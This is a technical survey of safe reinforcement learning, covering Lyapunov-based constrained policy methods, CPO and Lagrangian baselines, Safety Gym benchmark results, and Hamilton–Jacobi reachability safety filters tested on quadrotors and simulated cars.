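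$$L(x_0) \ge d(x_0) + \mathbb{E}[L(x_1)] \ge d(x_0) + \mathbb{E}[d(x_1) + L(x_2)] \ge \dots \ge D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$$

because $L$ is zero at the end and only the constraint costs remain. The second condition caps the whole chain at $d_0$. Nothing in this argument depends on the baseline itself, so any other policy that meets the first condition in every state also stays within the budget.

This is the same descent argument as in the stability proofs, but here it limits the expected total constraint cost. $L$ falls on average by at least the constraint cost of each step, but this does not show where the system ends up. In a single run, $L$ can even rise if a chance transition takes the agent to a more dangerous state.

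### Spending the unused budget

The simplest choice for $L$ is the baseline's own expected cost, $D_{\pi_B}$. It leaves very little freedom, since a new policy could never take a step that raises the expected cost, even if the baseline used only 2 of a budget of 5. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost $\epsilon(x) \ge 0$, which acts as an allowance:

$$L_\epsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t d(x_t) + \epsilon(x_t) \;\Big|\; \pi_B,\, x\right]$$

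The largest constant allowance is the unused budget divided by the number of steps that the baseline expects to take. With a budget of 5, a baseline cost of 2 and 30 expected steps, it is

$$\epsilon = \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{5-2}{30} = 0.1$$

At the start, $L$ equals $2 + 30 \times 0.1 = 5$, which is exactly the budget. A new policy $\pi$ then has to satisfy one inequality in each state:

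$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big)\, Q_L(x,a) \le \epsilon(x)$$

where $Q_L(x,a)$ is the value of $L$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the baseline afterwards. The inequality is linear in the action probabilities, so a standard solver can handle each state separately.

Suppose that from some obstacle-free state the baseline has 15 steps to go and an expected further cost of 1. Then $L = 1 + 15 \times 0.1 = 2.5$, and the average $L$ after the baseline's next step is 2.4. The new policy may raise that average to 2.5. If a riskier action leads to a state with $L = 2.8$, the policy can take it up to a quarter of the time, because $0.75 \times 2.4 + 0.25 \times 2.8 = 2.5$. Driving through an obstacle costs 1, which equals the allowance for ten steps. The agent may therefore do it for certain only if the shortcut leaves the baseline at least ten fewer steps to go, with the later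 risks unchanged.

The allowance can also vary between states. If the algorithm maximises the sum of the allowances over all states, only the state that the baseline visits least gets a nonzero allowance. If the baseline visits that state once in 100 episodes, the state would get an allowance of 300. The learning versions of the method use the same allowance in every state.

After each improvement, the new policy becomes the baseline and the algorithm recomputes $L$. If the new policy has an expected cost of 4 over 20 steps, the next allowance is 0.05. Chow and colleagues call this loop safe policy iteration. They proved that, with exact calculations, every policy stays within the budget and none does worse at the task than the one before.

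### Why the baseline has to be close to the optimum

A safe policy is not necessarily the best one the budget allows. The best policy might use its whole budget on one shortcut, breaking the local limit there. Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the best policy stays within the local limits.

The proof first shows that some auxiliary cost would turn $L$ into the optimal policy's own expected cost. Nobody knows that auxiliary cost in advance, but its size cannot exceed

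$$\epsilon^*(x) = 2\,\bar T\, D_{\max}\, D_{TV}(\pi^*, \pi_B)(x)$$

where $\bar T$ is the longest possible episode and $D_{\max}$ the largest constraint cost of one step. $D_{TV}$ measures how far the action probabilities of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the baseline differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the two never choose the same action. The theorem uses $\epsilon^*$ as the allowance. It has to be big enough to cover the optimal policy, and it grows with the distance between the policies, but over a whole episode it must still fit into the unused budget. That requires

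$$D_{TV}(\pi^*, \pi_B)(x) \le \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{2\,\bar T^2 D_{\max}}$$

This condition is very strict. If episodes last at most 30 steps and a step costs at most 1, the right-hand side of the example is $3/1800$, or one in 600, so two policies that never randomise would have to be identical. A second condition ensures that the optimal policy does not raise $L$ in the states it visits, but this condition allows no difference between the policies if some policy can incur the maximum cost at every step.

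Theorem 1 proves that the optimum can lie within the local limits, but it does not guarantee this for most baselines. Chow and colleagues concede that the theorem's condition is hard to check because it involves the distance to an unknown policy. In practice they rely on the repeated updates, which are not guaranteed to reach the optimum. The safety proof does not depend on the theorem.

### The grid world

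The first test was a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles between the start and the goal. Each move had a cost of 1 and a 5% chance of sending the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent could drive through obstacles, but each time added 1 to its constraint cost. In the standard setting, it had a constraint budget of 5 and at most 200 steps.

The main rival was the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget into a price $\lambda$ per unit of constraint cost:

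$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; C_\pi(x_0) + \lambda\,\big(D_\pi(x_0) - d_0\big)$$

The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's expected cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. Suppose the expected cost is 9, the limit is 5 and the learning rate is 0.01. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.04 per round. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and must reach 2 before the agent changes its behaviour, the agent exceeds the limit for 50 rounds. The method can eventually find the optimum, but it does not guarantee that the policies it produces before then stay within the limit.

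With known dynamics, safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density up to 50%. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the budget as the obstacles became denser. A simpler method, which spreads the budget evenly over the longest possible episode, hardly improved on its cautious starting policy. It permits an expected cost of only $5/200 = 0.025$ at each step, so the agent could almost never cross an obstacle on purpose, even though the total budget allowed five crossings.

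An exact linear programme also solves the problem, but it took more than 9,500 seconds on a 60 × 60 grid. Safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds, in 60 rounds of about 25 seconds each.

Chow and colleagues then removed the model and used neural networks to estimate the expected constraint cost and the number of steps remaining. These agents started from a random policy, so they did not meet the proof's first requirement, a baseline within the budget. Once an agent found a policy within the budget, all its later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and were more likely to exceed the budget during training, even though the team had searched extensively for a good $\lambda$.

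### Continuous control

A robot's state and motor commands are continuous, so there are infinitely many local limits. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) offers two ways to deal with this.

One of them, $\theta$-projection, corrects the parameters $\theta$ of the policy network. It replaces the separate limits with a single average over sampled states, which makes the calculation practical but gives up the check at each state. With a constant allowance, the result is the same constraint as in *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and three co-authors had published in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simplified form of CPO's update:

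$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top \Delta\theta + J_C - d \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the estimated slopes of reward and cost, $J_C$ is the current expected cost, and $d$ is its limit. The last condition keeps each update small, with $H$ measuring how much the policy's behaviour changes. If the current cost is 4 and the limit is 5, an update may raise the predicted cost by at most 1. The prediction is a straight-line estimate, so the real cost can exceed the limit.

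The other way, action projection, leaves the network alone and corrects its output. In each state, it moves the proposed action just far enough to meet the local limit. If $g_L$ is the slope of $Q_L$ with respect to the action, the corrected action is

$$a = \pi_\theta(x) - \lambda^* g_L, \qquad \lambda^* = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g_L^\top(\pi_\theta(x) - \pi_B(x)) - \epsilon}{g_L^\top g_L}\right)$$

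(The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda^*$, which would push the action the wrong way.) Suppose the baseline would drive at 0.5 m/s, the new policy proposes 0.9 m/s, and each extra m/s adds 0.4 to the expected cost. An allowance of 0.1 permits an extra 0.25 m/s, so the robot drives at 0.75 m/s. This works much like a safety filter, with a limit on expected cost in place of a safe set.

The team compared these methods with the Lagrangian one on four simulated tasks, each with two standard learning algorithms. The budgets were generous, allowing a running robot to break its speed limit in 50 of 200 steps and a robot collecting apples to hit two or four bombs per episode, depending on the algorithm. The Lyapunov methods soon brought the cost below the budget, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around it. In one of the eight comparisons, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward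 but exceeded the budget more often, and in another it did about as well on both counts. In the other six, it either performed clearly worse or exceeded the budget during training.

Action projection often learned faster than $\theta$-projection and with fewer violations, and Chow and colleagues present this as an advantage over CPO. However, the version of CPO they tested was their own $\theta$-projection, without the line search that the original CPO uses to check each update before accepting it.

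Chow and colleagues also tested the methods on a harder task, indoor navigation with a limit on collision energy. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often than the others, but every method was still above the limit at the end of training. The researchers attribute this to estimation errors, randomness and a limit that was too strict. They then ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot avoided the obstacles, but it wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path.

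### The 2019 benchmark and its successors

Each of these papers used its own tasks, which made their results hard to compare. In November 2019, OpenAI released a common set of environments, *Safety Gym*. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to argue for budgets as the standard way to specify safety. If a designer subtracts a penalty from the reward instead, they can't tell beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small makes the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may stop it from learning anything.

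The benchmark has 18 environments with safety limits, in which three simulated robots steer to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The layout changes in every episode. Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000. They tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods, built on the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, and scaled the results so that PPO without any constraint scores 1:

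| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit, end of training | Cost rate, whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed about 98%. CPO also did worse over training as a whole, where its theory should have helped most. Ray and colleagues had not expected this, and point out that it contradicts the original CPO paper, whose lead author was Achiam. They suspect that approximation errors are the cause. They had tuned the methods by hand, used three training runs per environment and left out a failure predictor that the original CPO had used.

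On the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian methods kept costs low but earned at most about 5% of the unconstrained reward, so much of their safety came from making little progress on the task.

Later benchmarks have not produced a clear ranking. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to OpenAI's environments, the Lagrangian method is a dependable but limited baseline. Methods like CPO earned less reward there on tasks with a speed limit but did better on navigation. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) uses planning problems from operations research. On these, CPO, FOCOPS and TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty balanced reward and cost most reliably, but no method was best at both. In *SteinGate* (2026), which introduces its own method, CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training.

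*CRAX* (2026) counts an environment as safe if the cost is below 25, the figure OpenAI used. Plain PPO was safe in 12% of the CRAX environments, and subtracting the cost from the reward raised this to 50%. Some newer methods do much better on particular tasks. The method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) exceeded the limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two navigation tasks, with rewards close to those of the best competing method.

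These comparisons leave out the Lyapunov methods. Ray and colleagues tested none. *CSPO* (2026) lists eleven constrained rivals and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight. Both lists include CPO, but neither includes a Lyapunov method. One plausible reason is that $\theta$-projection looked redundant because it is so close to CPO. Given that similarity, CPO's weak results in 2019 count somewhat against $\theta$-projection, but they do not test action projection.

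The scoring may also have worked against methods whose main advantage is safety during learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) criticises OpenAI's benchmark and its successor for judging safety by the cost of the trained policy. This criticism is a little unfair to Ray and colleagues, who also reported the cost over all of training.

### Estimation errors and rare disasters

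The safety proof requires the true $L$, but a neural network only estimates it. In the example with an allowance of 0.1 per step, suppose the network underestimates the next value of $L$ by 0.1 every time. Over 30 steps the errors add up to 3, and the true expected cost can reach 8 when the budget is 5. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their policies stay safe throughout training only if one ignores such errors.

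They suggest two remedies. When a policy exceeds the budget, the algorithm can stop improving task performance and only reduce the constraint cost until the policy is back within budget. The designer can also aim for a lower budget, such as 4 instead of 5. Both make violations rarer or shorter, but neither restores the proof. The abstract of the 2019 preprint used the phrase "safe policies", which the conference version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2021), changed to "near-safe policies".

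Berkenkamp and colleagues dealt with the same problem by including the model's uncertainty in the check, but only for small systems and under strong assumptions. *ActSafe* (2024) also learns a model, and aims to keep the expected cost within the limit throughout learning. It does so in OpenAI's environments with a policy of 750,000 parameters, far larger than those in earlier work on provably safe exploration.

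Another objection is that a limit on the average permits disasters in single episodes, even if every estimate is perfect. With a budget of 5, an agent could be on obstacles for all 200 steps of one episode in 40 and avoid them completely in the other 39. The 2019 benchmark's limit of 25 in 1,000 steps allows the same pattern.

One reply is to assign a cost only to the first hazard the agent hits in an episode. Chow and colleagues do this by adding a marker to the state that records whether the agent has already hit one. The expected cost then equals the probability of hitting any hazard during an episode, so a budget of 0.001 limits hits to one episode in 1,000. That may be good enough for a trained robot, but one that needs 100,000 episodes to learn could still have about 100 accidents.

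Ray and colleagues mention other limits that fit the same framework. A chance constraint caps the probability that the total cost exceeds some level. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. For the agent that fails in one episode in 40, the average over the worst 5% is 100, so the danger is easier to see than from the overall average of 5.

A budget of zero would rule out disasters altogether. It requires a baseline that never fails, and it restricts the agent to states from which the baseline has no chance of failing. Such a baseline may not exist in the grid world, where any move can slip onto an obstacle. If one exists, those states form a set that the agent never has to leave, much like the safe sets of reachability analysis.

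## Reachability analysis as a supervisor for any learner

Reachability analysis computes the safe set from a model of the system, so it does not require a baseline policy that never fails. A safety filter built on that set can supervise any learner, because the filter depends on the system's state, not on how the learner works.

This approach treats safety as a game. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005), one player steers the system away from the failure set and the other steers towards it. In the paper's aircraft example, each player flies one of the two planes. The second player can also represent wind, or a model parameter that the engineer doesn't know exactly. The solution of the game covers all trajectories, unlike a simulation, which checks one at a time.

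Whenever Mitchell and colleagues had to give one player an advantage, they gave it to the second, so that any error would make the unsafe region too large rather than too small. The second player may react to the first player's current action but can't foresee later ones. This can be very pessimistic. If the unknown number is the vehicle's mass, for example, the game lets the second player change it from moment to moment, which no real vehicle faces.

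Claire Tomlin's group then applied the analysis to learning in a scheme called guaranteed safe online learning via reachability, in which a reachability-based controller supervises the learning controller and guards against the worst allowed disturbance. *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013) describes a quadrotor that used the scheme to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how that vehicle moved. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) learned the disturbance bound during flight instead of fixing it in advance, and periodically recomputed the safe set. Their quadrotor learned an altitude controller that outperformed the one they had tuned by hand.

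*Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) used Gaussian processes to learn the disturbance. Fisac and colleagues combined these results in their 2017 preprint, which a control journal published in 2019. They also added a check during flight of whether the model was still reliable.

### Turning safety into a number

The analysis begins with a margin function $l$, which is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. For the quadrotor, a natural choice is the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer:

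$$l(x) = \min(x_1,\; 2.8 - x_1)$$

At an altitude of 0.7 m the margin is 0.7 m, whether the vehicle is hovering or plummeting. To tell these apart, Fisac and colleagues use the *safety value function*, which scores a state by the smallest margin that lies ahead:

$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\;\sup_{u(\cdot)}\;\inf_{t\ge 0}\; l(\xi(t))$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the state at time $t$ on a trajectory that starts at $x$. The innermost term is the lowest margin on that trajectory. The controller chooses its actions $u(\cdot)$ to maximize this margin, and an opponent chooses a strategy $\beta$ for the disturbance to minimize it. The safe set consists of the states where $V(x) \ge 0$.

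Suppose that by the model, full thrust gives the quadrotor 5.5 m/s² of net upward acceleration, and that the disturbance bound is 1.5 m/s². In the worst case, 4 m/s² remains. A vehicle falling at 2 m/s then needs

$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.5 \text{ m}$$

to stop. With a bound of 0.5 m/s², at least 5 m/s² remains and the vehicle needs 0.4 m. For a vehicle falling at speed $v$, well below the ceiling, the value function is the altitude minus this stopping distance:

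$$V = x_1 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $a$ is the worst-case acceleration at full thrust. At 0.7 m and 2 m/s, the wide bound gives $V = 0.2$, so the vehicle can stop at least 20 centimetres above the floor. At 0.45 m it gives $V = -0.05$, and the state is unsafe. With the narrow bound, the same state has $V = 0.05$ and is safe.

If the filter uses the narrow bound but the real disturbance accelerates the vehicle downward at 1.5 m/s², the filter starts braking at 0.4 m and the vehicle hits the floor at about 0.9 m/s.

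### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs inequality

Most systems have no such simple formula, so a computer has to find $V$ numerically. It does so for a game with a fixed end time $T$. Let $V(x,t)$ be the smallest margin between time $t$ and the end, with both players at their best. This function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

$$0 = \min\left\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\, f(x,u,d) \right\}, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x)$$

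The condition on the right applies at the end of the game, when no time remains and the smallest future margin is therefore the present one. The computer starts from this condition and works backwards in time.

$l - V$ is the present margin minus the smallest margin from now on. It can't be negative, because that minimum is taken over a period that includes the present.

The other expression is the rate at which $V$ changes as the game proceeds. The dynamics $f$ give the motion of the state, and the slope $\partial V/\partial x$ converts that motion into a change in $V$. The controller picks the action $u$ that makes this change as favourable as possible against the worst-case disturbance $d$. The term $\partial V/\partial t$ accounts for the decrease in remaining time.

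Since the smaller of the two expressions is zero, each state is one of two kinds. If the worst moment lies ahead, $l$ is greater than $V$, so the rate of change must be zero. This makes sense, because the lowest point of the trajectory stays the same while the system approaches it. If the worst moment is now, $l$ equals $V$, and $V$ may rise as the system moves away from danger.

The vehicle falling at 2 m/s from 0.7 m has not yet reached its smallest margin, and its current margin exceeds $V$ by 0.5 m. The loss of altitude alone would lower $V$ by 2 m per second. Braking at 4 m/s² raises $V$ by 2 m per second, because at that speed each m/s removed shortens the stopping distance by half a metre. The two effects cancel, as the equation requires.

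As the end time $T$ moves further into the future, $V(x,t)$ stops depending on $t$ inside the safe set, and the result is the $V(x)$ of the endless game. Its slope also provides the safe policy, which picks the action that raises $V$ fastest in the worst case:

$$\pi_S(x) = \arg\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\, f(x,u,d)$$

For the falling quadrotor this is full thrust. With $\pi_L$ for the learner's policy, the filter is a simple switch:

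$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_L(x) & \text{if } V(x) > 0 \\ \pi_S(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the edge of the safe set, any action that stops $V$ from falling would be enough. Fisac and colleagues apply the action that raises $V$ fastest, to leave some room for error in case the model is wrong.

### A bound from flight data, and how much of it must be right

To measure the disturbance, the program subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration it observes. If the model predicts 1.0 m/s² upwards and the vehicle accelerates at 0.6, the disturbance in that state is −0.4 m/s². A Gaussian process fitted to many such measurements gives a prediction $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and the bound is the interval

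$$\hat{\mathcal D}(x) = \left[\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,\right]$$

with $z \approx 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If the disturbance has several components, each one needs a wider interval. With three independent components, each interval must hold with a probability of 98.3% for all three to hold with 95%. The program computes these intervals on a grid of states and solves the game on the same grid.

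Since each interval covers only a single state, some of them may well be wrong. Previous work had assumed a correct bound everywhere, or at least everywhere outside the failure set, but Fisac and colleagues proved that the bound only needs to be correct on a single level set of $V$. Suppose that for some $\alpha \ge 0$, the true disturbance lies within the bound at every state where $V(x) = \alpha$. Then if a system starts with $V \ge \alpha$ and follows the safe policy, $V$ can never drop below $\alpha$, even if the bound is wrong at every other state. Because $V$ changes continuously, it would have to reach $\alpha$ before dropping below it, and there the bound is correct, so the safe policy keeps $V$ from decreasing further.

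In the braking example with the wide bound, the level set $V = 0.2$ includes a vehicle at rest at 0.2 m, one falling at 2 m/s at 0.7 m and one falling at 4 m/s at 2.2 m. Suppose a draught disturbs the air only in the lowest 0.2 m of the room. A vehicle that brakes in those states never enters the draught, so the error in the model does no harm. The simple switch would not protect the vehicle, because it lets the learner continue until $V$ reaches 0, and by then the vehicle may be in the draught. The theorem doesn't tell the designer which $\alpha$ to use.

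### Stepping in when the model looks wrong

Fisac and colleagues therefore also let the filter switch to the safe policy when new measurements cast doubt on the model, even if $V$ is still positive.

Ideally, the program would calculate the probability that the bound is right throughout at least one level set between the current value of $V$ and zero. The safe policy would take over when this probability fell to a chosen threshold. That rule gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe forever. But it requires the joint probability that many intervals hold, and the numerical methods available to the team could handle only about 25 sample states efficiently. That is very few for a whole level set, and the calculation may still be too slow for a small robot's computer.

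In practice they used a local test, which considers only the current state:

$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x) \in \hat{\mathcal D}(x) \,\big|\, \text{all measurements so far}\big)$$

The earlier bound ran from about −1 to 0 m/s², around a prediction of −0.5. If new measurements shift the prediction to −0.9 and leave the standard deviation at 0.25, the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound drops from 95% to about 65%. If the designer has set the threshold at 80%, the safe policy takes over until the probability is back above the threshold, and then the learner regains control. Checking this probability takes little computation, while computing a new safe set takes seconds or minutes.

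While the safe policy is in control, the probability that $V$ does not fall at that moment is at least $\lambda$. The actual probability is usually higher because some errors help, such as an unexpected updraught near the floor, which adds to the margin. But the guarantee covers only that moment, not the whole flight, and Fisac and colleagues describe the local test as a useful heuristic for keeping the vehicle out of regions where the model may fail.

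### Three flights

The team tested the method on two models of quadrotor, the Pelican and the lighter Hummingbird. A motion-capture system measured the state. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle level and held its horizontal position, so the learner controlled only vertical flight. The learner used a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the weights of a policy in the direction that improves performance. The policy was linear, with separate weights for climbing and descending.

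For a test of the simple switch, the Pelican started in mid-air with all the policy's weights at zero. Its task was to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The disturbance bound was fixed at ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. With zero weights the policy commanded no thrust, so the vehicle went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. Control then switched rapidly between the filter and the learner, which had little success at first. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after 60 it was roughly following the target. The vehicle never crashed, and once the learner could follow the target, the filter stepped in only during the fast descents.

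Another flight tested the updates to the safe set. The Pelican had the same target and the same initial bound, but started with weights that the team had tuned by hand. After 10 seconds of flight, the program fitted a Gaussian process to the data and took about two seconds to compute a new safe set, which was too large because there was too little data. The Pelican soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the confidence test repeatedly stopped it from approaching the floor. A third safe set, computed from the first 20 seconds of data, was larger than the original and smaller than the faulty one. The Pelican then went back to following the target without further interruption from the confidence test. Throughout the flight, its path stayed within this final set, although it left the more cautious initial one. The flight shows why updates need a check, since the update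 based on 10 seconds of data made the guarantee worse.

In the last experiment, the Hummingbird followed a slow up-and-down path with a bound of ±2 m/s², more than wide enough for normal flight. At about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor that pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the vehicle descended. Without the confidence test, the Hummingbird struck the ground several times, and did so again when its path next led into the airflow. With the test, the filter took over as soon as the measurements near the floor deviated from the model, and the vehicle stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. The paper shows only one flight of each kind, so it gives no success rate. The local confidence test worked even though the fan broke the theory's assumption that the disturbance depends on the state and not on time.

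All three flights used a model with only two state variables. As with Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, the grid makes larger systems require much more computation. *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) considers grid methods generally impractical above six variables, and Mitchell and colleagues found in 2005 that computations with four or five were slow but feasible. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) is among the papers that address larger systems, and other researchers have replaced the grid with neural networks.

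### What filtering does to learning

In the flight from zero weights, the filter's frequent overrides also slowed learning. The algorithm was on-policy, meaning that it learns from the results of its current policy's own actions. While the filter holds the vehicle above the floor at full thrust, the learner gets no data on what its own commands would have done.

Other researchers have reported a related problem, in which a policy that takes no account of the filter can keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter keeps replacing, so the system oscillates at the edge of the safe set. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Fisac and colleagues (2025) proved that a filter need not limit how good a policy can become in the long run, though many have concluded that it does.

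Their agent maximises its expected discounted reward under an absolute constraint:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left[s_t \notin \mathcal F \text{ for all } t\right] = 1$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the failure set. This is the constrained Markov decision process with a budget of zero. In each safe state $s$, let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to lead to another safe state. A perfect filter $\phi$ leaves all of these actions alone and replaces any other action with one of them.

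Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, the filter may change it, and the learner receives the reward for the action that the system actually takes. They prove that the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learner proposes, and that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. They also prove that a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, provided that its actions still pass through the same filter after training.

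The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered environment is just another Markov decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply. They keep their usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration. For the third, the key step is that the filter can output every safe action and nothing else, so

$$\sup_{a}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big\} = \sup_{a\,\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big\}$$

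where $V$ now stands for the expected future reward, not the safety margin. On the left, $s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action. The left side is one step of the Bellman equation in the filtered environment, and the right side is the same step for an agent that knows the safe actions and uses only those. Both problems therefore have the same solution.

Suppose that in some state a quadrotor needs a thrust of at least 0.6 to stay safe, and 0.7 is best for its task. If the learner proposes 0.3, the filter might apply 1.0 instead, and the learner gets the reward for 1.0. If the learner proposes 0.7, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter blocks only actions that no safe policy could use. However, in a state where the filter's substitute is the best action, training doesn't discourage the learner from proposing an unsafe one. A policy trained this way may therefore be dangerous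 without its filter.

The theorem assumes that the filter uses the full safe set, that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. Random effects can also mean that no safe set exists, as may be the case in Chow and colleagues' grid world.

Fisac and colleagues' flights don't meet these conditions. Their filter used a cautious disturbance bound, and in one flight the safe set changed twice within about half a minute. A cautious filter is harmless in the long run only if it never blocks an action that the best safe policy would take. In the braking example, a filter that assumes a disturbance of 1.5 m/s² when 0.5 would be enough forbids some fast descents, however long the learner trains. The theorem therefore strengthens the case for learning the disturbance bound, since a tighter bound that is still correct can raise the best performance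 the learner can reach.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium with a simulated car. In one task, it had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. The car's sensors deliver 72 numbers in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, far too many for a grid, so the team trained a neural network to approximate the safety value function, along with a fallback policy that tries to avoid failure. They built two filters from these:

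- The value-based filter uses the network's estimate to judge whether the car is safe, and otherwise applies the fallback policy.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It permits the action only if the simulated car reaches a known safe condition, which here means coming to a stop.

The learner was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The team compared its performance with the filter to that of the same algorithm without one, where an accident ended the episode, and to that of CPO. They trained each method five times per task, with 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task.

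With the rollout-based filter, the car had no accidents in any run. The value-based filter allowed some because of network errors, but fewer than either method without a filter. These counts cover only training for the task. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps, and the paper doesn't report how many accidents happened then. The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulator at every step, so on a real car its guarantee would again depend on how well the model matches the world. But the same filter works for new tasks as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

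By the end of training, the filtered policies did at least as well as the others. In the goal task, both filters led to about the same final reward as unfiltered training, and CPO reached that reward only after training for much longer. In the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more reward than all the others, including CPO after its extra training.

The theorem covers only the final result, not the speed of learning. In the circle task, the rollout-based filter made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed leads an unfiltered car into the wall, and that the filter prevents those wasted attempts. In the goal task the effect was small, since the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway. Conditions in both tasks differed from those of the quadrotor that started with zero weights. Soft actor-critic can reuse data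 from earlier policies, and the simulated car started well away from danger, or at least inside the wall. The quadrotor was in free fall from the first moment, and the filter had to step in almost at once. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning under a filter to future work.

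## Computing safe sets with neural networks

A quadrotor that moves only up and down has two state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10⁴ points. With six state variables, a grid this fine has 10¹² points, and storing one four-byte number at each takes four terabytes. Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) note in *DeepReach* that other researchers had handled seven state variables by using a very coarse grid, but that numerical errors then built up quickly.

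A neural network with a fixed number of weights can replace the grid and estimate the safety value function $V$ at any state. It is hard to train because nobody knows the correct values for a large system. Some researchers train the network by reinforcement learning, on the results of actions. Others train it to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs inequality at randomly chosen states.

### A Bellman equation for safety

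In discrete time, and without a disturbance for now, the safety value function satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u} V(x') \right\}$$

where $l$ is the margin to failure and $x'$ is the state that follows action $u$. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one after the next step.

This equation has false solutions, even though it looks like an ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum in place of a sum. Suppose the margin is at least −1 everywhere. Then setting $V = -1$ at every state satisfies the equation and classifies every state as unsafe. A learner that starts with this estimate never leaves it, because each update returns −1.

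Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved the problem with a discount factor. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which works on humanoid robots, explains the factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends now, only the present margin counts. If it continues, the score is the smaller of the present margin and the score of the next state. The average of the two outcomes is the discounted safety Bellman equation:

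$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\left\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u} V(x') \right\}$$

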